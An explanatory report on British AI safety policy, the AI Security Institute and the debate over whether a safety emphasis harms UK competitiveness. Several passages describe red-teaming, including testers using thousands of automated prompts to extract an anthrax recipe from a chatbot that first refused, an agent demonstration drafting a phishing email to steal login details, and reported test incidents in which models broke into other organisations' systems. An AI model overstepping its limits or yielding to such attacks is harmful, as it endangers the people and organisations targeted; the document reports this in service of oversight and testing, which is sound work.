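# AI safety and national competitiveness in the United Kingdom

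## Britain's safety emphasis and where it came from

Since 2023 the British government has put money, staff and diplomatic effort into reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It has made this work its main claim to influence over a technology built mostly by foreign companies. It runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable AI models and researches their risks, and it convened the first international summit on AI safety. Ministers have also discussed binding legislation for companies that build the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. People disagree about whether this has helped the country. Critics think Britain needed companies, computing capacity and capital more than a testing institute, because a country without them cannot shape anyone else's rules. Defenders answer that the safety work brings business and access that Britain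 would otherwise lack, or that Britain's commercial weakness has other causes.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about microbiology, whereas older systems did one job each. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) describes the field as the business of just a few American and Chinese companies. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and DeepSeek is a prominent Chinese one. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee point out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most of the strongest models come from firms outside Britain's jurisdiction.

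Britain has the researchers but no independent company at the frontier of AI. DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the world champion at the board game Go, started in London in 2010, but Google bought it in 2014, and Google DeepMind now builds frontier models for an American parent. Younger British firms such as ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Wayve, which works on self-driving cars, have narrower products. Ineffable Intelligence, a new model developer founded by a former DeepMind researcher, is not yet at the frontier. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the European Union's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight.

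### Before 2023

Ritchie and colleagues date British worry about catastrophic risks from AI to around 2012, when deep learning began to produce striking results. In 2014 the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger. Politicians mostly focused on other risks. A Commons committee in 2016 was concerned with biased algorithms, and a House of Lords committee in 2018 judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines.

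The same Lords committee suggested convening other countries as one realistic role for Britain in AI, an idea that lasted longer than the committee's scepticism. It wanted the country to define such a role after hearing how little Britain invested in AI compared with the United States and China. The peers proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019. So at least one early case for British AI diplomacy began from an existing commercial gap.

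Conservative governments in these years preferred light regulation. They left AI to existing regulators, who would judge it by how it was used. A medical regulator would deal with a medical tool and a financial regulator with a lending tool, but nobody would regulate the underlying model. The National AI Strategy of 2021 promised to make Britain "a global AI superpower" and put its proposals on catastrophic risk in a section at the end.

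OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, calls the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in its ministerial foreword.

### Governments, ministers and departments, 2023 to 2026

- February 2023: Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, creates DSIT.
- March 2023: DSIT publishes a white paper (a statement of intended policy) that keeps AI with the existing regulators and proposes no immediate new law.
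- Spring 2023: the government sets up an expert taskforce on the most capable models, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- November 2023: Sunak hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launch the AI Safety Institute, which takes over the taskforce's research.
- July 2024: Labour wins the general election. Keir Starmer becomes prime minister and Peter Kyle technology secretary.
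- January 2025: the government publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth through AI.
- February 2025: Kyle renames the institute the AI Security Institute.
- September 2025: Liz Kendall succeeds Kyle, and Kanishka Narayan becomes the junior minister for AI and online safety.
- 20 July 2026: Andy Burnham, also Labour, takes office after Starmer's resignation. He dismisses Kendall, abolishes DSIT and gives Narayan, as AI minister, a seat at the cabinet table.
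- 30 November 2026: Burnham announces a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and says he will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

When the government's AI taskforce became an institute in 2023, only part of its work moved. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities would stay in DSIT. Safety therefore got a named institution with a public profile, while the growth work remained ordinary departmental business. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness told a Lords committee that the taskforce, the institute and the summit had taken so much effort that much of what the government said about AI was about safety. The witness wished the government could talk about innovation with equal emphasis.

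The government abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI and AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Online safety went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Burnham also created a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government to drive AI strategy for growth and public services. It has no connection with the 2023 taskforce apart from the name.

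Narayan's post spans the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026). The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported that he is the first AI minister to attend cabinet. Some disliked the replacement of a department with a minister. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, thought DSIT had been a rare reorganisation with a clear logic.

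### How AISI tests a model

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In February 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it had two dozen researchers and first explained in detail how it meant to work (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Its approach has stayed broadly the same since.

AISI's testing depends on developers' consent. At Bletchley, the leading companies and a group of governments agreed that they should work together on testing the next generation of models, and AISI has built relationships with individual companies on that basis. It cannot test every model, so in 2024 it chose which to test by roughly estimating how dangerous they might be, based on the computing power used in training and how widely available the finished model would be.

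Testers then get access to the model, often before the public does, and examine it in several ways. Automated questioning requires the fewest resources. AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Staff use such results to decide what to examine more closely. In red-teaming, specialists try to get past the developer's safeguards. "Uplift" studies compare what a person with bad intentions could do with the model and with an ordinary web search.

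Agent evaluations test AI systems that plan and act over many steps. For the 2023 summit, AISI worked with METR, an independent evaluator, to prepare a demonstration in which an AI agent received a single instruction to steal a university student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a deceptive email, but failed to set up an account to send it from.

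*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report published in the Indian Express, describes red-teaming in practice. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually got a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. AISI's staff have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested.

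AISI sends its findings to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the newspaper that the company then tries to fix the problem and reports back. Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in April, that AISI had tested over 30 models and that it suggests mitigations as well as assessing safeguards. The company decides whether to release a model. AISI never certifies a model as "safe", and in 2024 it described its role as a secondary check.

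The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its results. It keeps details of its methods confidential, since anyone who knew them could game the tests, and it withholds commercial secrets and anything that touches national security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test it, and published its findings six days after the announcement. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and publishes research on broader questions. In one study it compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of models that companies keep on their own servers. The leading open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

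### "Safety" and "security"

The 2025 name change altered the institute's official concerns, though less than the publicity suggested. "Safety" had been a broad term that covered the effects of AI on society in AISI's first agenda, and one of the institute's early experiments examined class bias. Researchers told a language model about a teenager who liked French and history and asked it for career advice. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent, but 13% of the time when they were less affluent, usually suggesting becoming a historian instead.

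The term "security" excludes work of that kind. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office.

Loss of human control over AI systems remained a concern under the new word. Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, listed it among the subjects of the institute's research, alongside weapons and hacking. In the DSIT release he also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". AISI still lists human influence (the use of AI to sway people's views) and societal resilience among its research areas, and neither is security in the police or military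 sense. "AI security" in British usage is best read as covering the severe risks within AI safety, including loss of control but not everyday unfairness.

### The missing law

Sunak's government did not want binding rules for frontier developers in the short term but said it might consider them if circumstances changed, as Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* explains. Labour's 2024 manifesto went further, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". There was still no bill in 2025, when a Labour author reminded the party of that promise in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*.

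The promise had weakened early. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for legislation, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reports talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024, then of a consultation in late 2025, but neither had appeared by March 2026. Asked in Parliament whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, restated the old position that existing regulators should handle most AI at the point of use. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, had no AI bill either, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. In August Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing if it proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*.

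AISI cannot make anyone hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes an institute that depends on companies' goodwill, which only legislation could change. In 2024, when the institute was still new, a Commons committee was already worried by press reports that it had failed to get some models before release. In the autumn of 2026 its early access lapsed for 17 days, after the White House asked American developers to let US agencies finish their reviews first.

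Regulators also have no power to test an AI system before its release or to block a release they think too risky. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained about this in September 2026 in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a legal right to access models as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

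According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wanted a separate regulator, rather than AISI, to have the power to pause risky training or prohibit a release. AISI would continue to supply technical evidence. On 30 November, twelve days after the committee published its proposals, Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models.

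## The argument that a safety emphasis costs a country its influence

In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee told the government that it was concentrating too much on safety. The committee feared that Britain would lose the international influence it hoped to gain. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the committee's report, is still the clearest British statement of this argument, although it claims less than a quick summary suggests.

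### What the committee claimed

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It supported the government's general approach and called the summit a significant achievement, but it criticised ministers for turning during 2023 towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". The committee wrote that this would not, on its own, deliver the "commercial heft needed to shape international norms". SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) summarises the committee's warning that, unless it rebalanced, Britain would fall behind competitors, lose international influence and come to depend on overseas firms for a critical technology.

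The committee's evidence for the government's turn towards safety was mostly a timeline. In April 2023 ministers gave the AI taskforce £100 million to speed up British work on AI and secure "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI under the country's own control. By September the taskforce was focusing on risk. Meanwhile the government closed the AI Council, whose job included promoting the growth and use of AI. The minister said this was done to be more agile. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the peers that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks" while its plans for skills and industry slipped.

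The committee saw two ways in which a weak industry could reduce Britain's influence, one of which was a shortage of skilled people. Moez Draief, who ran the AI company Mozilla.ai, said that safety work often needs the skills engineers learn on commercial models. If the best engineers go abroad, the government will struggle to hire people who can examine a model properly. The committee therefore concluded that lasting leadership on safety requires a thriving commercial and academic sector. However, Draief was warning about a country that does not take part in "building or testing" models, and AISI does test them.

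The argument also concerned Britain's international standing. The Royal Academy of Engineering told the committee that if Britain did not become a hub for developing and using these models, it would probably lose influence in international discussions of standards. The committee quoted this but gave no example of a country that had lost influence this way.

The peers still considered safety important. They wanted faster action on cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, and better protection against discrimination. They also wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models and thought it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. No British government has yet made such tests compulsory.

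The committee thought it almost certain that AI would not threaten human life globally within three years, and highly likely that it would not within ten. It called wider concern about such a threat exaggerated. This judgement supports the rest of the argument, since an emphasis on severe risks looks more excessive when the risks are remote. The judgement would be harder to make now. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Burnham told MPs in November 2026 that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it.

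### The argument in four steps

The committee did not number its premises, but its reasoning, put in its strongest form, comes to this:

1. Britain puts safety ahead of opportunity.
2. Doing so weakens its AI industry.
3. A country without a strong AI industry cannot shape international norms, the shared expectations about how people build and use AI. These run from summit declarations and technical standards to binding rules.
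4. So the safety emphasis defeats its own purpose.

Whether Britain puts safety first depends on what one counts. Budgets would count against the claim, and the government answered with a budget. In her formal response, the technology secretary, Donelan (2024), put public investment in British AI since 2014 at over £3.5 billion, of which £100 million was for the AI Safety Institute. That is about 3%. The comparison flatters the government, because the institute was only a few months old. But the total also included £1.5 billion for computing, all of it committed during 2023, the year of the supposed turn to safety. (Labour later cancelled one part of that, a supercomputer in Edinburgh.)

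The committee had a better case on attention, which is harder to measure. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told it that the public rhetoric had changed but the work remained balanced. The first premise therefore seems a fair description of what ministers talked about in 2023 but a poor one of what they funded.

The second premise, that safety work damages an industry, is stronger than anything the committee wrote. The committee said only that safety work would not build one. A safety emphasis could do damage if AISI took engineers or money that companies would otherwise have had, if rules raised costs, or if talk of danger put investors off. Britain has no safety law for frontier developers, so rules cannot have done much damage, though uncertainty about promised rules might have. Evidence for the premise would include companies naming safety policy as a reason for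 leaving Britain, or faster growth in a similar country without the emphasis. If companies that left or stayed away gave other reasons, that would count against it.

The Conservative peer Lord Ranger, whose remarks are in Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*, said small British AI firms had complained to him about publicity, telling him that the conversation about regulation and safety "drowns out their success stories". He also said the same firms were so successful that foreign investment was drawing them to markets such as the United States.

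The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Because that premise uses the word "cannot", a single country that got its rules adopted elsewhere without a strong AI industry would refute it. A milder version, that such influence is rare and easily lost, would take several such cases to refute. The committee's report contains material against the strict version. The peers traced the European Union's approach partly to its customer base, and a large market can matter to foreign companies even if it has few AI developers of its own. They also thought that Britain could strengthen its position in technology diplomacy by designing its own regulation and setting an example. The Glenlead Centre told the committee that failing to legislate would reduce Britain's influence, making it a "rule-taker", because businesses would follow the stricter rules of other countries.

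Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the purpose of the safety emphasis is influence. AISI also finds faults in models that British people use. If developers fix those faults, the work does some good whether or not it gives Britain influence abroad.

The argument has continued since the government that provoked it left office. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Kyle (2025) said in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025* that a nation's sovereign interest "rests on its technological edge". *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reported an October 2026 warning from the government's science advisers that Britain could end up as a "high-value AI customer". Only Vance treated worry about safety as the obstacle,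 while Kyle and the advisers were asking for more British technology.

### The government's reply and the Lords debate

Donelan did not accept that there was a conflict. She argued in her response that rules make the public trust AI, that trust leads people and firms to use it, and that use brings innovation and growth. She turned down the committee's suggestion of a publicly commissioned British language model, saying the market was too immature. In a second letter, in May 2024, Donelan (2024) claimed that a "Bletchley Effect" was leading other countries to cooperate more closely on AI safety. Her example was an agreement between the British and American safety institutes to develop a common approach to testing. If she was right, safety work was giving Britain influence directly, without British companies first having to grow.

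By then the two sides were arguing mainly about other issues. The committee's chair, Stowell (2024), wrote that she was pleased the government agreed on the stakes and the overall approach. She wanted more action on copyright and market competition, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) records the House of Lords debate on the report, held on 21 November 2024 with Labour now in office. Stowell restated the argument and told the House that the greatest danger was missing the opportunities. She said France had spent an estimated €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60% more than Britain. She still wanted mandatory safety tests, but only for the largest and riskiest models. Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative AI minister, described innovation and safety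 as the "essential trade-off in AI policy".

Other speakers gave reasons to doubt this picture, and three different positions can be found in what they said.

Patrick Vallance, the Labour science minister, held that safety adds to commercial strength. He said that people have to trust AI before they will adopt it, and that this was why the government had promised binding rules for the most advanced developers. He added that companies lacked certainty and wanted some guidelines. Evidence that customers buy products because someone has tested them, or that investors choose Britain for its rules, would support this position. But greater trust may not help British AI companies, because a British hospital that trusts AI more may simply buy more American software. That may improve the hospital and make the country more productive, but it does not give Britain an AI company or any bargaining power.

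Jim Knight, a Labour peer, gave reasons to think that safety and commercial strength are largely independent. Frontier AI needs large markets, huge computing power, energy, skilled people, data and a lot of money. Britain had limited access to markets after Brexit and limited computing power, energy and investment, and these limits would exist even if AISI did not. He wondered whether Britain had already missed its chance.

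Some later evidence fits Knight's account. *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (Shehadi, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved plans for a British data centre in April 2026 because of high energy costs and uncertainty over copyright law. Copyright law is regulation, but it has little to do with testing models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI was also planning to double its London staff of 200, and Anthropic was planning offices for 800, so Britain's interest in safety doesn't seem to have put either company off.

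In 2023 Microsoft alone promised to spend £2.5 billion on British data centres over three years. If the government closed AISI and spent its £66 million a year on computing instead, that would equal about 8% of Microsoft's planned yearly spending.

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, thought safety worthwhile even at a commercial cost. He worried about losing control of AI altogether, and complained that the committee had given existential risk seven paragraphs out of 259. He quoted the astronomer Martin Rees, who had compared protection against catastrophe to fire insurance and thought it worth "a substantial premium". The Labour author in LabourList went further in 2025 and wanted Britain to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence, AI smarter than humans. Companies would lose a business they are spending heavily to reach, which the author accepted for the sake of "the right kind of growth".

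The case for safety work on safety grounds alone holds even if that work weakens British industry. But it depends on influence, because the dangerous models will mostly come from abroad, and British safety work offers little protection unless developers in California and China change what they do. So someone who cares only about safety still has a reason to care about British commercial strength, if that strength is what makes foreign developers listen.

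People can hold more than one of these views. In one speech, Knight blamed Britain's weakness on markets, computing and investment, and also said that the risk of human extinction from AI needed a regulatory response.

### Two meanings of "opposed"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "opposed", which can mean two things. It can mean that safety and commerce draw on the same budget, or that safety contributes less to influence than commerce does, so that every pound spent on safety is a loss. Safety and commerce can compete for the same budget even if safety contributes at least as much to influence.

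Suppose a government has 100 units of money and effort to divide between commerce (C) and safety (S), and wants as much international influence as possible. The table uses invented numbers to show the result under two assumptions about where influence comes from.

| Commerce (C) | Safety (S) | Influence if it is C × S | Influence if it is C + half of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 95 |
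| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 55 |

The figures can be compared only within a column. In both columns, each unit spent on safety is taken from commerce. When influence is C × S, more of either makes the other worth more. Starting from 90 for commerce and 10 for safety, an extra unit of commerce would add 10 to influence and an extra unit of safety would add 90. The best division is 50/50. When influence is C plus half of S, an extra unit of commerce always adds 1 and an extra unit of safety always adds a half, so the government should put everything into commerce.

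The Lords committee was much closer to the C × S view. It wrote that leadership in safety and commercial prowess were closely linked, but it asked for a rebalancing because it thought Britain was too near the bottom row of the table. Anyone who wants Britain to give up safety work for the sake of influence has to assume something like the last column instead.

The example leaves out the peers' main disagreement. If Vallance was right, some of the units spent on safety come back as commerce. Knight's view implies that moving units out of safety adds very little commerce, because energy prices and access to capital stay the same.

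Events in 2026 bear on the choice between the two formulas. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered AISI access to its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, wrote that officials suspected the American government, as well as the companies, of having a say in such access. AISI had not become worse at testing, but Britain had no means of insisting. That is what C × S predicts for a country with plenty of safety expertise and little commercial strength. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), written after Washington had temporarily limited access to earlier models, has similar advice: build the national strengths and alliances that give a middle power leverage. (A middle power has real diplomatic and technical resources but no frontier industry on the American or Chinese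 scale.)

Safety expertise may even limit a commercially weak country's freedom to act. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said AISI's special access to American models was partly why the government wanted to stay in step with Washington. Jones was criticising Burnham for not joining more than 20 countries in calling for global rules on AI.

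The United States looks more like the last column. It gives its testing body about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, and it still had the power to limit other countries' access to the best models. But America's commercial strength is already enormous, so its example is weak evidence about a country that could not reach that level even if it spent all 100 units on commerce.

Britain's record before September fits poorly with the strict form of C × S. AISI got early access to the original Mythos model when Britain's commercial strength was low. Mint's *AI oversight* attributes AISI's credibility partly to its lack of commercial conflicts of interest and its distance from Silicon Valley. Neither formula allows for the benefit of this independence. If Britain had a frontier company of its own, rival developers might be less willing to let a British government body examine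 their unreleased models.

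## Whether the safety emphasis has held back British AI business

If putting safety first has weakened British AI, companies must have lost public money or engineers, borne the cost of rules, been unsure about future rules, or faced nervous investors. There is British evidence on all of these, but it is much stronger on money and law than on staff.

### Public money

DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £240 million for the four years to 2029–30, or £60 million a year, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to growing alarm about AI, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing. If AISI spends all the extra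 money in the same four years, its funding will average £90 million a year.

For comparison, the government promised £2 billion for its AI action plan over the same period, according to Highways Magazine. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports a pledge of up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University, a year after Labour cancelled an earlier one there. The American investment company Blackstone promised £10 billion in 2024 for a data centre in Northumberland. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024, or about £85 billion.

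| Spending | Amount | AISI's original £240m as a share | £360m as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI action plan, four years | £2bn | 12% | 18% |
| UKRI's AI funding, four years | £1.6bn | 15% | 23% |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | £750m | 32% | 48% |
| Blackstone's planned data centre | £10bn | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| American private AI investment, one year | £85bn | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The first two rows probably overlap, because UKRI runs some programmes on the government's behalf.

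Whether AISI's budget looks large depends on who might have had the money instead. It is a noticeable share of public spending on AI, well above the 3% implied by Donelan's 2024 figures, which went back ten years. Small companies could have used the money. The Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology companies, found that the government had given £456.5 million in grants to the 1,000 British AI firms that had raised the most private capital, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s AI plan of action needs to shift into overdrive*. AISI's original four-year budget would have increased those grants by half.

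But the same firms had raised £20.2 billion privately. The £240 million is about 1% of that, and too little to build a frontier company. AISI's budget for the whole of 2025–26 equals about seven hours of investment in American AI companies at the 2024 rate.

The Budget of October 2026 gives critics better evidence. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) divides its AI package of just over £700 million into about £415 million for security, £140 million for British AI companies and purchases from them, and £120 million for growth around the country, plus a little for chip design. Nearly 60% of the new money was therefore for protection, but most of that has nothing to do with examining frontier models. It includes £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence, which Britain would need even if it bought all its AI abroad and had no view on how other countries should govern it. The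 package also came on top of the £2 billion plan, which is mostly about computing, skills and adoption. The first premise, that Britain puts safety ahead of opportunity, therefore describes the new money in this Budget fairly well but the combined total poorly.

techUK, the technology industry's trade association, had itself asked the government to give AISI more money. It considers the institute a real source of expertise and influence. Its members include large American companies, so its support doesn't prove that small British developers feel the same way. UKAI, a trade body for hundreds of British AI firms, was gloomier. It warned before the Budget that Britain risked "becoming a vassal state" of foreign technology companies, as ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports. What it wanted was more investment in British AI and computing, and it did not blame AISI for the shortage.

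### Technical staff

AISI has just over 100 technical staff, compared with the 86,139 people who worked in British AI in 2024. Comparing the totals understates AISI's possible effect on industry, because few of those 86,139 people could break a frontier model's safeguards. Losing a hundred engineers with that skill would be serious for a small industry.

AISI's engineers might not otherwise have worked for British companies. Two of its early senior recruits, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have about 1,200 staff in London between them, and both can pay far more than a government body. If AISI closed, many of its engineers would probably go to American companies in London. Britain would keep the jobs, but not much of the bargaining power that the Lords committee was worried about.

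Young companies complain about finding staff. The Startup Coalition wants founders to have access to talent "without visa friction", which is a complaint about immigration rules. AISI could still have outbid a British start-up for a particular engineer, but working out how often that happens would require knowing what other offers its recruits turned down.

### What the law requires now

A frontier AI company operating in Britain must obey data protection, equality and consumer rights laws, as well as the rules of any sector that uses its product, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The Online Safety Act also applies in specific areas, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But no British law requires a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities before release, or to publish a plan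 for managing them.

Parliament has recently been loosening rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some limits on automated decisions, according to HSF Kramer, another law firm. The Commons also rejected a Lords amendment that would have made AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. The Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in May 2026, would let businesses test AI products under a temporary relaxation of existing rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

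Some US states have stricter laws, which Tam lists in *United States*. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. California added two laws on outside evaluation and audits of AI in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

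OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so they have binding safety duties at home that they don't have in London. Yet California isn't losing them to Britain, which suggests that such duties aren't enough to drive frontier companies away. Investors, engineers and computing presumably matter more to them. Jim Knight told the Lords something similar in 2024.

Copyright law troubles frontier developers more than any other British law. In the autumn of 2026 Narayan said it was "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model in Britain because of copyright, and that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence anyway. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the legal claim to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought it overstated. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses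 other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. The practical obstacle is the cost of obtaining rights to the enormous collections of text used in training.

Developers seem able to avoid that obstacle by training elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company that makes image models, for copying its photographs to train one of them. Getty dropped that claim when it accepted that there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A law that pushes training abroad may harm British data centres more than it harms the companies that would have rented them.

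Narayan had a motive to exaggerate, since he was explaining why he didn't want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". But he is also the minister responsible for AI, and he named copyright, energy and data centres as the obstacles to frontier development in Britain.

### The delayed AI bill

Uncertainty about future rules can delay investment even where current rules are light. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, and its owner cannot easily get the money back if the law changes, so investors may do better to wait until they know what the law will be. Companies interested in Britain have been waiting since the summer of 2024.

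That September, DSIT planned to use the bill to make companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers, according to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). Sixteen companies had made those commitments at a summit in Seoul earlier that year, promising to assess their models' risks, define which risks would be intolerable, and say what they would do if a model posed such risks. The Tony Blair Institute consulted companies, academics and campaigners and recommended that the law at first cover only well-resourced developers of highly capable systems. It also wanted a clear timeline for any later bill, so that developers would know what to expect.

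The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed their AI bill to stay close to the new Trump administration, and because they feared that regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. When asked in Parliament for a timetable in January 2026, Narayan answered that the government did not speculate about future legislation. Yet the government had already said that it needed new laws on frontier AI, copyright and chatbots, as the Conservative peer Lord Holmes complained in Computer Weekly that spring.

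Pressure for a law grew in the summer and autumn of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes two proposals that followed. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Some peers proposed a "kill switch", a power for ministers to order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre in an emergency. The Cabinet Office rejected it, arguing that people could still develop or misuse AI elsewhere.

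Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología* reports that OpenAI also asked for a law, and that its head of European policy said the company supported stricter British rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful systems, including itself, but not for start-ups. In October the government said it was examining stronger legal protections, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

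By late November the government was again waiting to legislate. In its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, it stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, according to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated to MPs that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislated further. He hopes for that agreement in November 2027. If a bill has to wait until then, it will arrive about three years after a draft was first expected, at the end of 2024.

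According to the Guardian, concern about business delayed the safety law in 2025, which is the reverse of the second premise. The delay may still have harmed business. Vallance accepted in 2024 that companies lacked certainty, and the government could have provided it by either passing the bill or dropping it. Any harm came more from indecision than from caution, although there would have been no such bill without the safety emphasis.

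A narrow law on frontier developers would mostly affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and hardly any British-owned firms would have to comply at first. It could later apply to a company such as Ineffable Intelligence if its models became powerful enough. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that a company with billions to spend can much more easily afford expensive independent testing, so rules that OpenAI supports may also protect it from challengers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a broader law covering the whole AI supply chain, which would affect many more British firms.

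British customers might also lose out if developers responded by releasing models late or not at all. This has happened in the European Union, where Meta withheld a new model in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation.

### Research on regulation and investment

The best-known study of how technology regulation affects investors concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. If the two markets would otherwise have moved together, any gap between them afterwards measures the law's effect. The number of weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18% relative to the United States, and the average deal size fell by about 40%.

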